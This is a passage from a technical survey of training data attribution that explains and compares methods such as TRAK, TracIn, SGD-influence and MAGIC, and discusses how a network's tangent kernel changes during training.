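The estimate understates some effects more than others, so it can change how examples rank. Suppose an example has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0 with all others, a target of 1, an initial output of 0, and a penalty of 0.01. Its true effect on its own prediction is 0.990, but the estimate is 0.0098. If the training set also contains an exact copy, the true effect of either one falls to 0.0049, and the estimate is 0.0025. The unique example's true effect is about 200 times that of the duplicated one, but its estimate is only about four times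 as large.

Zhang and Zhang found the same pattern in real data, where the estimate was less accurate for training images in sparsely populated regions. This is a drawback because investigators are often looking for unusual examples.

Computing the exact effect from the infinite-width kernel avoids the problem. Zhang and Zhang compared the predicted effects with those of actual retraining for the 40 most influential training images. The correlation was above 0.99 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a width of 80,000, and about 0.97 at a width of 10,000. But the networks had a single hidden layer, and only its incoming weights were trained, which is close to the setting where the kernel theory is exact.

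### TRAK

TRAK, which stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, applies the same ideas to ordinary networks. The "after kernel" is the eNTK at the end of training. Park and colleagues compute the scores as follows:

1. Reduce the output to a single number, the margin f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a two-class logistic regression, however many classes there are.
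2. Linearise the margin around the trained parameters. The network becomes a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the margin.
3. Use random projection to shorten each gradient to a vector φ_i of k numbers.
4. Estimate the effect of leaving out each example with one Newton step, a standard approximation for logistic regression.
5. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
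6. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to exactly zero.

The full estimate in step 4 is

φ_q^T (Φ^T R Φ)^(−1) φ_i (1 − p_i) / (1 − h_i)

where Φ stacks the projected gradients, R is a diagonal matrix with entries p_i(1 − p_i), and h_i is the leverage for this regression. Park and colleagues found that R and the denominator made little difference in practice, so TRAK uses

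φ_q^T (Φ^T Φ)^(−1) φ_i (1 − p_i)

In the ridge example, dropping the denominator would cut the second example's score to a third. Dropping it matters less after projection. With k features and no penalty, the examples' leverages add up to k, so for k = 4,000 and 50,000 images they average 0.08. Dropping the denominator should matter much more for a small fine-tuning set, where k can be close to the number of examples.

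Training on subsets probably compensates for some of what remains. Park and colleagues introduced it to handle duplicated examples better. With subsets, the averaged error 1 − p_i also includes errors from networks that never trained on example i, which are closer to the errors the exact formula needs. If a duplicate of example i remains in the subset, such a network's error is small, as it should be.

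On CIFAR-10 in 2023, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 separately trained networks and k = 4,000. It reached 0.329 when the 100 sets of parameters came from different points in five training runs. Correcting for training noise with the earlier CIFAR-10 estimate would raise 0.355 to roughly 0.46.

The main competitor at the time was datamodels, which fit a score for each example directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained networks. TRAK achieved a comparable LDS with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Among training examples with non-zero datamodel scores, TRAK's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the datamodel scores, which is low but much higher than the 0.03 for influence functions. Two methods with similar LDS can evidently still differ considerably in how they score single examples.

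An experiment on facts learned by mT5, a small language model, best shows this view's appeal. At finding the training texts that state a given fact, TRAK did much worse than the word-matching formula BM25 (0.42 against 0.77 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct text always comes first). But when Park and colleagues retrained the model without the texts each method had selected, accuracy on the facts fell by 34% for TRAK and 10% for BM25. Removing the texts labelled as stating the facts lowered it by 12%. The model may have pieced some answers together from several texts, or learned patterns such as that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian, and a search for texts that state the fact would miss the texts behind such answers.

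### Damping

When a model has more parameters, or more projected features, than training examples, the examples leave it unconstrained in some directions. The curvature matrix then has no inverse, so most methods add a damping constant λ to its diagonal. In a direction with curvature μ, the gradient is multiplied by 1/(μ + λ) instead of 1/μ. If μ is 0.0001, a λ of 0.01 reduces this factor from 10,000 to 99.

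If λ is much larger than every μ, all directions have nearly the same factor and the score becomes a plain product of gradients, as in the one-step formula. Damping therefore determines how much a score accounts for the other examples. Damping has the same algebraic form as the penalty in ridge regression, but the network was not trained with that penalty, so a heavily damped score describes the retraining of a different, more constrained model.

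Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising the damping term λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of an influence-function method. They also explained why keeping more projected features sometimes lowered the LDS in the original work on TRAK. More features bring the curvature matrix closer to having no inverse, so they need more damping. With λ tuned, keeping more features raised the LDS. A comparison between two attribution methods may therefore reflect how well each was tuned.

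Tuning λ by LDS requires the many retrained models that attribution methods are supposed to make unnecessary. Wang and colleagues propose a substitute that uses only the trained model. Let g be the gradient of the query's output and F the average outer product of the training examples' loss gradients, which stands in for the Hessian. Compute

t_k = g^T (F + λI)^(−k) F g, for k = 1, 2, 3

ξ = t_2 / √(t_1 t_3)

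and choose the λ for which ξ, averaged over a set of queries, is closest to 0.5.

ξ is a weighted mean of the factors 1/(μ + λ), one for each direction, divided by their root mean square. It is close to 1 when damping makes all the factors nearly equal, and close to 0 when a few flat directions have far larger factors than the rest. A value of 0.5 is a compromise between the two.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression to a music-generating transformer. The chosen λ generally did much better than no damping and was often close to the best value. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the analysis behind the rule concerns a simpler influence function. The theory gives only a condition under which increasing λ still improves a version of the LDS. The target of 0.5 comes from experiments, where 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, and nobody has shown that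 it also suits other measures of attribution quality.

### Lost certainty instead of a changed prediction

Influence scores estimate how far a prediction would move. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, instead estimate how much less certain it would become. They replace the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The eNTK of the trained network supplies the covariances. With noise variance σ², the remaining variance at the query is

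v = K(x_q, x_q) − K(x_q, X) (K + σ²I)^(−1) K(X, x_q)

The information loss from removing a set of examples is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variance without them to the variance with them. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

In the ridge example, with σ² = 1 and the query x = 1, the variance is 1/6 with both examples and 1/2 without the second. Removing the second example therefore loses (log 3)/2 ≈ 0.55 nats of information, while removing the first loses only 0.09 nats.

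These formulas don't use the targets. If the second target were 1 instead of 4, the fitted weight would be 0.5 with or without that example, so its leave-one-out effect would be zero, but the information loss would still be 0.55 nats. The score also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it. However, an outlier or mislabeled example doesn't receive a high score merely because its error is large.

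Information loss also handles groups better than a sum of individual scores, because removing one of two identical examples loses little, while removing both can lose a lot. For large datasets, Tailor and colleagues use a related quantity, information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty from training on the chosen examples alone. They choose examples one at a time, and after each choice they subtract from the query's gradient the part that the chosen examples already explain, which helps the search avoid near-copies. Information gain and information loss agree in the limit of large σ², but there both depend only on the squared kernel values between the query and the chosen examples. They no longer include the correction for the rest of the data that distinguished this view from the one-step formula.

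Tailor and colleagues compared their scores with TRAK and with influence functions based on the EK-FAC approximation. Every method could use only the final trained network, so TRAK ran without its ensemble. In one test, they marked 50 CIFAR-10 training images per class with a small pattern and gave them the wrong label, then checked how many of the 50 each method ranked at the top for a test image with the same pattern. Information loss found all of them, similarity of internal features found 98.5%, EK-FAC found 5.8%, and TRAK found 0.9%, which is no better than chance.

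This result is weaker evidence against TRAK than it seems. TRAK multiplies each training image's score by the network's error on that image, and this error is close to zero for the marked images once the network has learned them. Even a perfect leave-one-out score could fail this test, as with the fifty documents that teach one fact.

Influence methods also did badly at choosing small training sets. Networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images reached 35.3% accuracy when the images were chosen by information gain, 30.8% when they were chosen at random, 23.2% with EK-FAC and 15.7% with TRAK. Much of the influence methods' deficit came from unbalanced classes. Requiring equal numbers of images per class helped considerably, but information gain still gave higher accuracy.

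The methods' results were much closer when Tailor and colleagues deleted the top-ranked examples, retrained, and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. The information-based scores were clearly best on Fashion-MNIST, but TRAK nearly matched them on CIFAR-10. For a BERT language model, EK-FAC did best when few examples were deleted. Every method could delete only examples with the same label as the query. This may have favoured the information-based scores, because their lack of a sign matters less within one class.

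## Fourth view: follow the training run step by step

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that practitioners rarely train modern networks even close to convergence. A network with more parameters than examples also has many minima. For example, the toy network f(x) = b a x fits x = 1, y = 3 whenever ab = 3, and its kernel depends on which pair of values training reaches.

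An example's influence also depends on the order of the data. Suppose a model with one parameter, f(x) = wx, starts at w = 0 and trains once on each of two examples, A (x = 1, y = 1) and B (x = 1, y = 0), with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5. If A comes first, w rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. Without A, w would have stayed at 0, so A's effect on the output at x = 1 is 0.25. If B comes first, it leaves w unchanged because the model already outputs 0, and A then raises w to 0.5, so A's effect is 0.5.

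A's effect is therefore twice as large when it comes last. The kernel at the end of training is 1 in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference. Multiplying the kernel by the final error on A gives A a higher score in the run where it had less effect, because that error is 0.75 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes last. The fourth approach avoids this problem by tracing each example's effect through the actual sequence of updates.

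### TracIn: add up the one-step effects

Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, applies the one-step formula every time training uses an example, then adds up the results:

TracIn(x_q, x_i) = Σ_t η_t ∇ℓ_q(θ_t) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

The sum runs over the steps t that used example i. The score measures the fall in the query's loss, so a positive score means that the example lowered that loss. TracIn is thus a sum of eNTK blocks, each weighted by the errors at that step, much like the path kernel's integral.

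If every step were very small and used one example, the scores of all the examples would add up to the total fall in the query's loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume single-example steps and plain gradient descent. For larger batches, Garima and colleagues divide each step's effect among the batch's examples according to each example's gradient.

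Replaying every step takes too much computation, so the practical version evaluates the gradients only at saved checkpoints, as if training had visited the example at each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may reduce accuracy. On a small MNIST network, Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full sum than the last one did, because the gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. The first-order approximation was less of a problem, as the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

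A test on CIFAR-10 supports the idea that timing matters. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and ranked all the images by self-influence. Using the 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and using the 150th ranked more trucks there, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. When they combined several checkpoints, the top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. This is good evidence that TracIn finds bad labels, but the test doesn't compare any score with the effect of training without the example.

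### How later steps change an earlier effect

If we apply TracIn to the output instead of the loss, example A scores 0.5 in either order, because the training step on A raises w by 0.5. When A comes first, the step on B then undoes half of that rise, but the score doesn't include this.

SGD-influence, which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced in 2019, does include such later steps. Suppose two training runs use the same batches, but their parameters differ by a small vector δ. Their gradients then differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the current batch's loss. After the next step, the difference between the runs is therefore

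(I − ηH) δ

Leaving example i out of step t starts such a difference, of size η_t ∇ℓ_i(θ_t), and every later step multiplies it by another factor of this kind. At the end of a run of T steps, the example's influence through that one step is

−η_t ∇f(x_q)^T (I − η_(T−1) H_(T−1)) … (I − η_(t+1) H_(t+1)) ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

with the query's gradient taken at the final parameters. If the loss is an average over a batch, the result is also divided by the batch size. In the example where A comes first, the step on B has a Hessian of 1 and so a factor of 1 − 0.5, which turns A's 0.5 into the correct 0.25.

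In a direction with curvature μ, each later step multiplies the difference by 1 − ημ. If ημ is 0.01, a hundred steps shrink the difference to about 37% of its original size. The difference persists in a flat direction and grows where the curvature is negative.

TracIn replaces all these factors with 1. Garima and colleagues defend this by saying that TracIn explains how the query's loss changed between the start and end of training, not what would have happened without an example. TracIn therefore credits both copies of a duplicated example, unlike leave-one-out. This is a reasonable way to account for a training run, but it can rank an example highly even if later training erased that example's effect.

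### SOURCE: treat the run as a few segments

SGD-influence needs the parameters and the curvature at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* proposes SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each.

This makes the sum easy to compute. If an example contributes the same gradient g at each of K steps, with a constant learning rate η and Hessian H, its total effect on the parameters at the end of the segment has the size

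Σ_k η (I − ηH)^k g = (I − (I − ηH)^K) H^(−1) g

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. In a direction with curvature μ, the gradient is therefore multiplied by (1 − (1 − ημ)^K)/μ. Take η = 0.1 and K = 100. If μ is 1, the multiplier is almost exactly 1, the same as 1/μ in the influence function. If μ is 0.001, the multiplier is 9.95, close to the ηK = 10 that TracIn would use, while 1/μ would be 1,000. SOURCE thus behaves like an influence function in directions where training has converged and like TracIn where it has not. A short segment also has an effect similar to damping, but its strength comes from the training run rather than from a separate constant.

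The effects from one segment then pass through the factors of all the later segments, so SOURCE can distinguish early training examples from late ones, but not by when they were used within a single segment. It is also less accurate if the curvature changes quickly within a segment.

### AdamW, learning rate and remaining steps

Most language models train with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. Leaving an example out of one step changes both averages, which changes later steps even if the later gradients stay the same. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends SGD-influence to trace a change through the parameters and both averages together. This method, AdamW-influence, takes about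 three times as much memory and computation as an efficient version of SGD-influence.

To test it, they left an example out of one step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and recorded how the loss on other inputs changed. When training passes through the data once, this is the same as deleting the example with all randomness fixed. The GPT-2 runs made three passes, so there the test covers only one of the example's three appearances. The table gives Spearman's rho between predicted and measured effects:

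| Network and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10^(−3) | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10^(−5) | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10^(−3) | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10^(−5) | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10^(−4) | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10^(−5) | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10^(−6) | 0.156 | 0.276 |
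| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10^(−7) | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every setting, but the scores for the MNIST networks and Llama were still poor at the higher learning rates.

In the toy network, SGD-influence is less accurate at a high learning rate. After one step on x = 1, y = 3 with η = 0.1, it estimates the effect of that step on the prediction at x = 2 as 1.08, while the true effect is 1.04. With η = 1, the estimate is 18 and the true effect is 14. The error grows because the formula uses the gradient at the parameters where the step ended, and a larger step changes that gradient more.

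Each later step adds an error, because the factor I − ηH ignores how the curvature differs between the two runs. These errors pass through the remaining steps along with the estimate. If an example is seen near the end of training, few steps remain, so its estimate accumulates few errors. On MNIST, Deng and colleagues found that AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a late batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tried. They also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example from the original run alone, and its ranking of the errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the ranking of the measured errors.

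The same trade-off appears when researchers use the scores to choose training data during a run. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate by its predicted effect a fixed number of steps ahead. Of the horizons they tried, the best for the fully connected network was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001, and 25 at 0.0001.

The good results in the table come from very mild training. According to the reported settings, every run lasted fewer than 100 steps. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 10^(−5), each parameter of the MNIST networks could move by only about 0.001 in total, and these networks can't have learned much. The Llama run's 64 steps all fell within a 100-step warm-up, so its learning rate never reached the values listed.

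### MAGIC: differentiate through the whole run

All the methods so far approximate the derivative of the final prediction with respect to each example's weight in training. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computes this derivative exactly. It fixes the initial parameters and the data order, so that the result depends only on the weights of the examples, then works backwards from the end of the run. For plain gradient descent on summed losses, the calculation is

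s_T = ∇f(x_q), s_t = (I − η_t H_t) s_(t+1)

influence of example i = −Σ_t η_t s_(t+1) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

where s_t is the sensitivity of the query's final output to the parameters at step t, and the sum runs over the steps that used example i. These are the factors of SGD-influence in reverse order. Starting from the query means that a single backward pass gives the scores of all the training examples, including every appearance of each. For AdamW, s_t also contains the sensitivities to the two running averages.

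Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the others. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one A100 processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods can reuse most of their work for other queries, while MAGIC has to start again for each one.

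MAGIC's predictions are very accurate when few examples are removed. After deleting random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retraining, Ilyas and Engstrom measured an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right magnitude, which LDS doesn't measure. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because every retrained model used the original random seed, whereas TRAK is designed to predict the average over seeds.

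The training run also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Standard training runs often aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could make a run smooth by training normally for a few hundred steps and attributing only the training after that, but the scores then omit whatever the network learned in those first steps.

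Even an exact derivative gives only a linear prediction. In the toy network, let the example's weight be u, so that u = 1 is normal training and u = 0 leaves the example out. After one step with η = 0.1, the output at x = 2 is 4 + u + 0.04u². The derivative at u = 1 is exactly 1.08, but removing the example lowers the output by 1.04. MAGIC would predict a drop of 1.08, because it follows the tangent at u = 1 to u = 0. The gap widens as more data change, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that the LDS fell as they went from removing 1% of the data to removing 20%.

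### Many queries at once

Explaining 500 predictions with MAGIC takes 500 backward passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number. The backward pass is linear in its starting vector, so starting it from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' influence scores. The method runs a limited number of such passes, then approximates each query's scores by the closest combination of the results. Finding that combination also requires one forward pass through training, with derivatives, for every backward pass.

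They propose two ways to choose the weighted sums. MAGE aims to reproduce the full table of scores with the smallest total squared error. SPELL instead gives every query equal importance. With 500 queries, their LDS after removing 1% of the data was:

| Method | Backward passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Small language model, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.236 | 0.298 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.335 | 0.393 |
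| MAGE | 100 | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| Exact MAGIC | 500 | 0.909 | 0.995 |

A fifth of the passes therefore gives about half of the exact method's score. With 100 passes, MAGE captured about 97% of the total squared size of the CIFAR-10 scores, but its LDS was only 0.343. A few queries with very large scores dominate the squared error, while LDS counts all queries equally.

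Choosing better sums has a limited benefit. When Chen and colleagues used the exact scores to choose 50 directions, with every query weighted equally, the LDS on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.395. The scores of 500 different queries evidently don't fit well into 50 dimensions. If only a few predictions matter, it is better to use the passes to compute exact scores for those.

The exact results also show that the error from assuming linearity depends on the setting. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.909 to 0.778. On TinyStories, where they only fine-tuned a pretrained model on 2,048 passages, it stayed at 0.996.

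### A test while models learn arithmetic

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its abilities. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether MAGIC works while a model acquires a new one. It uses language models with 86 and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was arithmetic, presented as worked examples, isolated facts, verbal descriptions and code. The arithmetic included two-step problems such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test was 200 problems of this missing kind, and the larger model eventually solved them all.

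Differentiating through the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps failed because the running sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Growth of 0.4% per step compounds to a factor of about 10^53 over the run, while the largest single-precision number is about 3 × 10^38. Limiting the size of the sensitivity during the backward pass kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 and 0.168 on two seeds. Each LDS was computed from 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish it from zero. With the limit, the scores are also no longer exact derivatives.

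Over 100 steps, the same growth is only a factor of about 1.5. Lee and colleagues therefore continued training the larger model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and attributed only those steps. For each window, they retrained 48 times, each time with 1% of the text removed. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the one that began when the model had just started to solve test problems.

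A plain product of gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS of 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows of the larger model, and close to zero on four windows of the smaller one. This suggests that the kernel at a single checkpoint doesn't predict even a short stretch of training. But part of the failure may be because these products ignore AdamW's scaling. Lee and colleagues also tried SOURCE, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit before producing any scores.

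MAGIC's accuracy depended heavily on the training recipe. On the smaller model, with 256 text blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200, and −0.08 for 400. With 512 blocks per step, it was at least 0.97 in the main comparison, and with 64 it was 0.08. But the windows with larger batches also had fewer steps, so these results don't separate the effect of batch size from that of step count.

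AdamW's square root also causes problems because its slope becomes infinite as the average squared gradient approaches zero. Lee and colleagues added a small constant inside the root, since the scores overflowed without it. With a constant of 10^(−6), the LDS was 0.96. With 10^(−4), the model no longer learned arithmetic at all, so changing the training recipe to make attribution easier can remove the ability that someone wanted to explain.

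The scores were also specific to each run. When Lee and colleagues trained on identical blocks but changed the batch size, the optimiser or the constant, the correlations between the block rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns among the formats were more stable. In the window where the first correct answers appeared, worked examples were about 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the text overall, and 2.4 times as common among the most harmful 5%. Web text was rare in both groups.

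Lee and colleagues then deleted one format at a time and trained for eight passes from the same checkpoint, a far larger change than removing 1% of the blocks. Without worked examples, the models solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without isolated facts they solved 126, and without code or verbal descriptions about 140. The effects followed the same order as the formats' shares of the most helpful blocks, but the scores gave little indication of how large they would be. Each format's average score was close to zero and changed sign between windows, so adding up the scores of the worked examples would probably not have predicted the complete loss of the ability. Some of that loss may have little to do with arithmetic, since the test problems used the same format as the worked examples.

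## Does the kernel stay the same during training?

Whether the kernel must stay the same depends on which of the four views is used. Measuring one training step requires only the kernel at that step, and following the whole run allows the kernel to change at every step. A surrogate with a single kernel uses one snapshot to account for thousands of steps. An influence function computed from a finished network allows the kernel to have changed during training, but requires it to stay nearly the same when the network is retrained without the example.

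Some changes are harmless. Suppose the kernel at time t is c(t) K(x_q, x_i), so that it grows or shrinks by the same factor for every pair of inputs. Gradient flow then gives

f_T(x_q) = f_0(x_q) − Σ_i K(x_q, x_i) ∫ c(t) g_i(t) dt

The integral doesn't depend on the query, so the network is a kernel machine in the ordinary sense, and the main objection to the path kernel doesn't apply. The toy network is an example, because its kernel changes from 5 x x' to 5.85 x x' but remains a multiple of x x'. The objection applies when similarities change relative to one another.

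### Measuring how far a kernel has moved

Researchers use several measures of kernel change, and each misses something. Take two training examples with labels 1 and −1, and suppose training changes their kernel matrix from [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]:

| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance from the start | 1 minus the cosine between the two matrices, each read as one long vector | 0 | 0.11 |
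| Label alignment | y^T K y / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²), with ‖K‖ the Frobenius norm | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Trace | Sum of the diagonal entries | 2 | 4 |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1 | 2 | 1.75 |

The trace measures the kernel's size, and the other three ignore size. Label alignment is high when examples with the same label are similar and examples with different labels are not. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the network can easily learn. Trace and effective rank would not change if the kernel kept its eigenvalues but rotated to favour different distinctions between inputs. Kernel distance usually would, although it can miss changes in small but important parts of the kernel.

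### Training from scratch

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of a ResNet20 over 200 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured its velocity, which is the kernel distance between two points in training 0.4 epochs apart, divided by that interval. The velocity dropped sharply in the first few epochs and then settled at a low but non-zero value. A run with a constant learning rate showed the same pattern, so scheduled cuts in the learning rate don't explain it.

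They also stopped ordinary training at various points, linearised the network there, and trained only the linearised model. Switching after three or four epochs gave a third or less of the error from switching at initialisation. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network for all 200. A single kernel can therefore roughly match the accuracy of full training over the last half or more of a run, but it cannot account for what the network learned before the switch.

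The early epochs also determine which low-error region the network ends up in. When Fort and colleagues copied a network after two or three epochs and trained the copies on different batches, the error did not rise along the straight line between the copies' final parameters. Copies made earlier usually ended in separate low-error regions. If removing an example early in training sends the network to a different region, a linearisation around the original endpoint may predict the result poorly.

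In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared how much networks and kernels improve with more data. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish synthetic images of dogs and horses, and fitted a power law relating test error to the number of training images. The decay exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the eNTK at initialisation. With ten times as much data, the network's error therefore falls by about 51%, and the initial eNTK's by about 35%.

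Freezing the kernel later in training didn't close the gap. Fitting a kernel taken after training on 16,000 images gave an exponent of only 0.103, probably because that kernel already captured much of what more data would have added. Kernels also kept improving as the networks they came from were trained on more images, up to about a million. So part of an example's value comes from improving the features, and a frozen kernel leaves that part out.

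Vyas and colleagues dispute the idea that the kernel enters a slow phase after a few epochs. On logarithmic axes of test error against training time, the kernel's error barely changed for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, and then fell along a nearly straight line until the network had fitted over 95% of its training data. The two findings are compatible. If error falls as a power of time, each doubling of training time reduces it by the same proportion, but doubling from epoch 1 takes one epoch, while doubling from epoch 16 takes sixteen. The studies also measured different things, since a kernel can change a lot without becoming more accurate. In both studies, the kernel kept changing while the network was still learning.

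The kernel changes in both size and shape. In networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) found that the trace rose throughout training while the effective rank fell for much of it, so the kernel grew larger and concentrated on fewer directions. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) bases its theory on the trained features because analyses with a fixed kernel aren't designed to capture such a fall in dimension.

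Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of examples persists, which is a weaker kind of stability than a fixed kernel and may be more common. In an MNIST experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the norms of the kernel blocks between different digits stayed relatively stable during training. This gives the assumption some support, although the norms measure only the size of an influence, not its sign.

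### Width, learning rate and initial scale

Width is one of three settings that largely determine how much the kernel changes. The kernel changes less in wider networks, but the widths used in practice may be far too small to keep it fixed. Vyas and colleagues found data-scaling exponents of 0.276 and 0.279 for networks with base widths of 16 and 1,024 channels, both well above the infinite-width value of 0.213. At a fixed amount of data, making the networks very wide eventually raised their error towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

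Nikolaou and colleagues estimate that in their experiments feature learning disappeared at widths less than a tenth of those typical of large language models. This doesn't imply that language models have constant kernels. As Vyas and colleagues point out, the equivalence with a kernel applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, and language models have far more training examples than that.

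A small learning rate also brings training closer to the fixed-kernel theory. In *Is deeper better?* (2020), the test error approached that of the infinite-width kernel as the learning rate fell, while larger rates produced feature learning. But a small rate is not always enough at ordinary widths. Vyas and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and still measured an exponent of 0.262. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training at a very low learning rate still beat linearised training when both started in the first few epochs, but not when they started later.

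The last setting is the scale of the initial parameters. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes its effect in two-layer networks. When the initial parameters are very large, a small relative change is enough to fit the data, so the kernel hardly changes. When they are very small, the loss stays flat for long periods while individual neurons slowly turn towards useful directions. The loss drops suddenly when one of these neurons grows, and each drop corresponds to a new feature.

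A changing kernel can make a network worse. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found tasks on which linearised networks did better than the originals, which overfitted mostly because their kernels changed. Linearised networks could also be used to rank some tasks by how hard they were for real networks. Neither result shows that a linearised network reproduces the original's predictions.

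### Kernels taken after training

The kernel of a finished network often predicts nearly as well as the network itself. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports an error of 2.11 kelvin for a network that predicts a temperature for each material. Regression with the network's final kernel had an error of 2.24 kelvin, and regression with its initial kernel had an error of 21.7. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) also found that final kernels were much better than initial ones, for MNIST digits and for telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. In Vyas and colleagues' experiments, the final kernel, fitted to the network's training set, was almost as accurate as the network.

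These results are good evidence that the final kernel contains what the network learned, but they don't show that the kernel was constant. If it had been, the initial kernel would have worked as well. In fact, the final kernel can represent the network however it was trained. In a network with L layers, ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^L. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

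J_x θ = L f(x)

The network's output is therefore exactly a weighted sum of its own final tangent features, with weights θ/L. In the toy network, J_x is (bx, ax) and θ is (a, b), so their product is 2abx, which is twice the output. A linear model with these features can always reproduce the network, however much the kernel changed during training, but regression on the training set may not find the right weights.

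Even so, a surrogate built on the final kernel can credit the wrong examples. For example, a network might learn to detect wheels from pictures of trucks and later use this to recognise cars. The final kernel treats pictures of all wheeled vehicles as similar, so the surrogate divides the credit for a car prediction among them and cannot identify the truck pictures from which the network learned to detect wheels.

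A compromise that takes little computation is to average the initial and final kernels, which approximates the path kernel from its two endpoints. This works if the kernel changes steadily and the training errors stay about the same size, but neither is typical. Suppose the similarity between a training example and a test input rises from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3. The similarity that mattered was close to 1 if the network made most of its progress on the training example before the rise, and close to 5 if it did so afterwards. Fort and colleagues' measurements suggest that an equal average gives the initial kernel too much weight for most of the run, though errors are also largest in the early epochs. Using several checkpoints, as TracIn does, would remove much of this guesswork.

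### Silent alignment

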